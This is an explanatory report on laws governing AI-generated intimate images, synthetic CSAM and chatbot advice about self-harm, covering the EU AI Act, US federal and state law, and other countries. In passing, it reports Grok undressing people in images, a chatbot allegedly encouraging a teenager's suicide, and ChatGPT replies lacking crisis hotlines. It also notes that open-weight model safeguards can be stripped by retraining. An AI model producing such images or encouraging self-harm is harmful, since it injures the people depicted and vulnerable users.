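| **GV-1.3-002** | "Establish minimum thresholds" that a system must meet before release | Yes | No |
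| **MS-2.7-008** | "Verify fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls" | Yes | No |
| **MG-4.2-002** | Follow a response plan after harmful output and study what caused it | Yes | No |

The tags don't always match how the harms arise. People make models that reproduce a particular woman's likeness in sexual scenes by fine-tuning (training a finished model further), but the fine-tuning check has no tag for abusive imagery. NIST also lets each company choose its own release threshold, so a company could set a very low one and still follow the suggestion.

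The profile gives little guidance on how a chatbot should answer someone in crisis. The most relevant suggested action, MP-3.4-006, is to involve users in tests that cover crisis situations.

Nobody can fine a company just for ignoring NIST's profile, but a plaintiff might cite the company's failure to take a recommended action as evidence of carelessness. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Under that law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with the profile.

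### What the EU ban covers

The European Union added two practices to Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI. One concerns intimate material showing a real person, and the other CSAM. The first prohibition applies only when the material meets all four of these conditions.

| Condition | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | A believable face, voice or body, even in an impossible setting | Cartoons and physically impossible bodies |
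| **Identifiable** | A real person whom others could recognize | An invented adult |
| **Intimate** | Genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks, bare female breasts, or sexually explicit activity | Partial nudity that shows none of these |
| **Without consent** | No explicit consent to this particular use | Free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent |

A fake nude can count as realistic even if the invented body looks nothing like the person's own.

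The ban's definition of "intimate" excludes edits that only put someone in underwear or swimwear, as some of Grok's did, and edits that remove a woman's hijab. Brightening a leaked nude photograph is also outside the ban, because the edit doesn't expose anything new.

The CSAM ban is broader because it has no exception for consent and does not require a recognizable child. It takes its definitions from a 2011 directive that covers realistic images of children who don't exist. The definitions cover only visual material, so they exclude sexual stories about children.

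Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that national law can provide a defense for work with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. Police investigations and some safety testing can qualify.

### When a company breaks the ban

A provider, the party that puts an AI system on the market, breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to produce the forbidden material. It also breaks the ban if it offers a system with an innocent purpose that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification. A company may therefore build a model that can draw nudes, but it must take steps to stop people from using it to make nudes from a classmate's photograph.

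Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives examples of safeguards:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- designing safe prompts and controlling the output
- checking prompts while the system runs
- classifying and filtering content
- restricting how people may use the system and detecting abuse
- letting people report material and acting on their reports

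A provider doesn't need every item on the list. Its safeguards must suit the particular system, keep up with the state of the art and withstand foreseeable misuse, including simple ways around them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. By this standard, xAI's decision in January to limit Grok's image editing to paying users would have been inadequate on its own, since subscribers could still undress people in images.

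The required success rate is unclear. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recital it is enough for safeguards to sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it, so a court could apply the stricter wording. Nobody yet knows whether a regulator would accept the small failure rate in OpenAI's tests of its image system.

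The rule is narrower for deployers, who use a system under their own authority. They break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image editor for ordinary pictures does not break the ban if the editor produces a nude by accident.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore probably doesn't apply to a boy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, even if the company behind the app is breaking it. Whether he has committed a crime depends on national law.

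### Three systems under the ban

| System | Likely position of the provider | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Nudification app** | Illegal unless it can reliably show that the person depicted agreed | Whether authorities can find the operator |
| **General chatbot with image editing** | Legal with adequate safeguards | How often the safeguards may fail |
| **Altered open-weight model** | Whoever removes the safeguards and releases the result is responsible for it | When the original developer is also responsible |

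The regulation requires a nudification app to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A box for the user to tick is not enough, because the user's word is weak evidence of what that person agreed to.

A regulator could start by giving a general chatbot the kind of plain request that AI Forensics tried on Hugging Face's image editors. A provider would have difficulty defending a product that complied with such a request.

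Liability is hardest to settle for altered open-weight models. Köver explains that if someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards, the result counts as a new system, and that person is liable for it. Whether the original developer remains liable depends on how easy the change was. Retraining a model to undo its refusals is probably a significant technical modification. Leaving out a separate filter may take almost no work, so a developer whose model has no other protection could still be liable. The regulation doesn't define when a modification becomes significant.

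### Fines and enforcement

Under the AI Act, fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. An order to withdraw the product may threaten that business more than the fine.

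The European Commission's AI Office enforces the ban against providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. It can inspect offices, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that defies its orders.

National authorities handle most other cases, including small nudification apps that run on somebody else's model. In Germany the responsible authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has more than 40 new positions for its AI duties, according to Köver.

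INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) notes that the ban can also apply to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. INHOPE, a network of 58 hotlines for reporting CSAM, adds that banning a system doesn't remove images already in circulation. A fine also does little to deter an anonymous operator abroad.

Criminal law may soon cover some of the same systems. In June 2026 EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a revised directive that addresses AI systems designed or adapted to make CSAM. The directive still needs formal adoption, and member states would then have to write it into national law.

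### The objections to the EU standard

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organization, in the policy brief *Addition to the AI Act*. But they warned against holding developers liable for every possible misuse, because any safeguard can be bypassed. They argued that whoever removes a safeguard should be liable.

The final regulation, adopted three months later, largely follows this advice. It covers only misuse that is possible without significant modification. Which corrections are reasonable depends partly on a system's release strategy, including open-source release. According to the preamble, the limits on free expression and business are narrow because the ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented.

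This is a good answer to who is liable, but it doesn't settle how much protection is enough. A flexible standard can adapt to new technology that would soon make a fixed list of filters out of date. But volunteer developers, unlike large companies, usually can't pay lawyers to interpret "reasonable and adequate," so some may stop releasing image models even if no regulator would have fined them.

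Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also wanted apps to get consent from everyone shown in an edited image, except in art and satire. The regulation requires a system for collecting consent only when a product is intended to make intimate material. Their broader rule would have covered removing a hijab from an image, but it would also have applied to someone brightening a holiday photograph with strangers in the background.

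### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, targets people who publish the images and platforms that host them. It does not ban nudification apps, or making a fake nude of an adult without sharing it or threatening to share it.

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The act covers real photographs and "digital forgeries," which a reasonable viewer must be unable to distinguish from authentic images. A defendant might therefore argue that the act does not cover a picture with a visible "AI-generated" label.

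Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. They must remove copies too, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The FTC enforces the requirement and sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the deadline took effect. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a complaint site if a platform misses the deadline. Neither the letters nor the complaint site shows how often platforms comply.

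Critics worry that platforms will remove lawful pictures. A platform has little time to check a request, and it risks a penalty for removing too little but faces no liability under the act for removing too much in good faith. The deadline can also come too late for a victim, since a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon.

Some states go further. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law under the First Amendment. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, condemned nudification apps and Grok's conduct but called the law "ridiculously overbroad." A law closer to the EU's might be easier to defend because it would spare companies that take reasonable precautions.

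### Reporting CSAM

US law requires companies to report CSAM they know about, but not to search for it. A large company that knowingly and willfully fails to report it can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

Congress had a constitutional reason for not requiring companies to search users' files. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, usually by requiring a warrant, but not searches by private companies acting on their own. If the government forces a company to search, a court may treat the company as a government agent and exclude from trial any evidence the company found.

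Riana Pfefferkorn warned about such prosecutions in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025), after the FTC settled with Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, over its failure to block CSAM. An order meant to protect children could help some defendants. Any US law requiring AI companies to scan every upload would face the same problem.

The EU also relies on voluntary detection for now. INHOPE reports that temporary rules allowing companies to look for CSAM will apply until April 3, 2028, while negotiations continue on a permanent law.

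### Synthetic CSAM and the US Constitution

The US Supreme Court ruled in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, largely because making them involves abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children. The court reasoned that virtual images record no crime and that producing them creates no victims.

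Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. To count as obscene, an image generally has to appeal to a sexual interest, be patently offensive and lack serious value. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) it does protect possessing obscene material at home.

| Image | Position under US federal law |
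|---|---|
| **Recorded abuse of a real child** | Illegal to make, share or possess |
| **A real child's face in an altered sexual image** | Illegal by statute, which several appeals courts have upheld |
| **Wholly synthetic and obscene** | Illegal to make or share; possession at home is disputed |
| **Wholly synthetic but not obscene** | Possibly protected |

In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled on the dispute over private possession in the case of Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accused of using an image generator to make thousands of obscene pictures of children. The judge dismissed the charge of possessing the pictures at home but allowed charges of producing and distributing them. The government appealed.

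Image generators weaken the reasoning in *Ashcroft* because some offenders train them on pictures of past victims. But a model can also produce sexual images of children without being trained on any record of abuse, and the court rejected the argument that real and virtual images could both be banned because they are hard to tell apart.

### The UK, South Korea and Australia

Other countries differ in whether they punish people for making a sexual deepfake or only for sharing it. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), written for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares laws on images of adults.

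| Place | Making an image | Maximum prison sentence listed |
|---|---|---|
| **England and Wales** | A crime, as is asking someone else to make one | None listed; only a magistrates' court can try the case |
| **South Korea** | A crime | 7 years for making; 3 years for possessing, buying, saving or watching |
| **Australia, federal law** | An aggravating factor when someone transmits the image | 6 years for transmitting; 7 years if the offender also made it |
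| **Victoria, Australia** | A crime | 3 years |
| **Florida** | A crime, as is asking someone else to make one | 5 years |
| **Netherlands** | A crime, as is possession | 1 year for making or possessing; 2 years for distributing |

The English offense comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally created the image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. They don't have to prove a motive, so a defendant can't escape conviction by calling the image a joke.

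By June 2027, EU states must set minimum criminal rules on sharing sexual deepfakes. Bailie describes those rules as covering sharing and threats to share, so a country could meet them without punishing someone who makes an image and keeps it.

South Korea makes it a crime to watch such images as well as to make them. This could reduce demand, but to enforce it, police may have to examine what people have viewed in private. Long maximum sentences are also little indication of how often police investigate.

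UK law has long banned indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, even if no real child was involved. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would also ban making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate CSAM, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Police could then act against someone who has such a tool before finding any images. The offense depends on what the tool is designed for, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary image generator that someone misuses.

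### Why dangerous advice has fewer rules

Lawmakers can define a forbidden image by what it shows and whether the person shown agreed to it. Dangerous advice is harder to define, because a ban based on wording alone would also cover textbooks, news reports and novels.

Criminal liability for encouraging harm usually depends on what the speaker intended. In England and Wales, encouraging suicide carries a sentence of up to 14 years in prison, and encouraging serious self-harm up to five, but prosecutors must prove intent. A court cannot convict a chatbot, and its developer usually wants it not to produce such content. The Texas ban on AI systems that encourage self-harm is also limited by an intent requirement.

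Free speech protections are a further obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court considered the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The court upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide, including with words, but struck down its ban on advising or encouraging suicide, though encouragement may be the greater danger from a chatbot.

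Instructions can receive less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals, which an AI company is unlikely to do. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), another appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book.

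A chatbot may be different, because a plaintiff can challenge its design as well as its words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with much of her suit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to rule that its output was protected speech. The parties later settled. Other courts can use the decision as an example but are not bound by it.

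A new EU directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned certain manipulative systems and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a chatbot that pressures a lonely teenager, but probably not to one that simply gives a bad answer.

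The UK's Online Safety Act requires social networks and search services to protect children from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Its drafters focused on content shared between users, so a private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside the act. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties might not cover replies that are harmful but legal.

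### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most civil claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's information. It does not protect a service from claims over information it helped create, and it does not limit federal criminal law. The section may block a victim's claim against X over a fake nude that a user uploaded, but if Grok made the picture, the victim can argue that xAI helped create it.

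AI companies can reply that the content comes from other people, because users write the prompts and others wrote the training text. This argument is more convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it writes new praise for a suicidal user's plan. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court ruled that a service loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot's own encouragement would probably meet that test.

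Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230, but the court did not decide the question. If courts read the section broadly, they could dismiss many of the suits over suicides and shootings before trial. Even under a narrow reading, plaintiffs would still have to prove a defective design, a failure to warn or some other fault.

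### Companion chatbot laws

New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user, without trying to list everything a chatbot must not say. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Suicide and self-harm** | Operator must have a protocol for detecting signs of risk and referring users to crisis services | Operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
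| **Reminder that the chatbot is not human** | At the start and every three hours | When a user could be misled; every three hours for known minors |
| **Sexual content** | No specific rule | Measures to keep the chatbot from showing known minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct |
| **Enforcement** | State attorney general | Suits by people who suffer harm, with at least $1,000 per violation |

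These laws avoid some of the free speech problem because they mainly regulate the operator's precautions. They also don't require proof that a company wanted a user to die. Their definitions may be broad enough to include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for companionship.

Hotlines were missing from ChatGPT's answers in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, which suggests that a protocol can still work badly. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but not how many users needed a referral and didn't get one.
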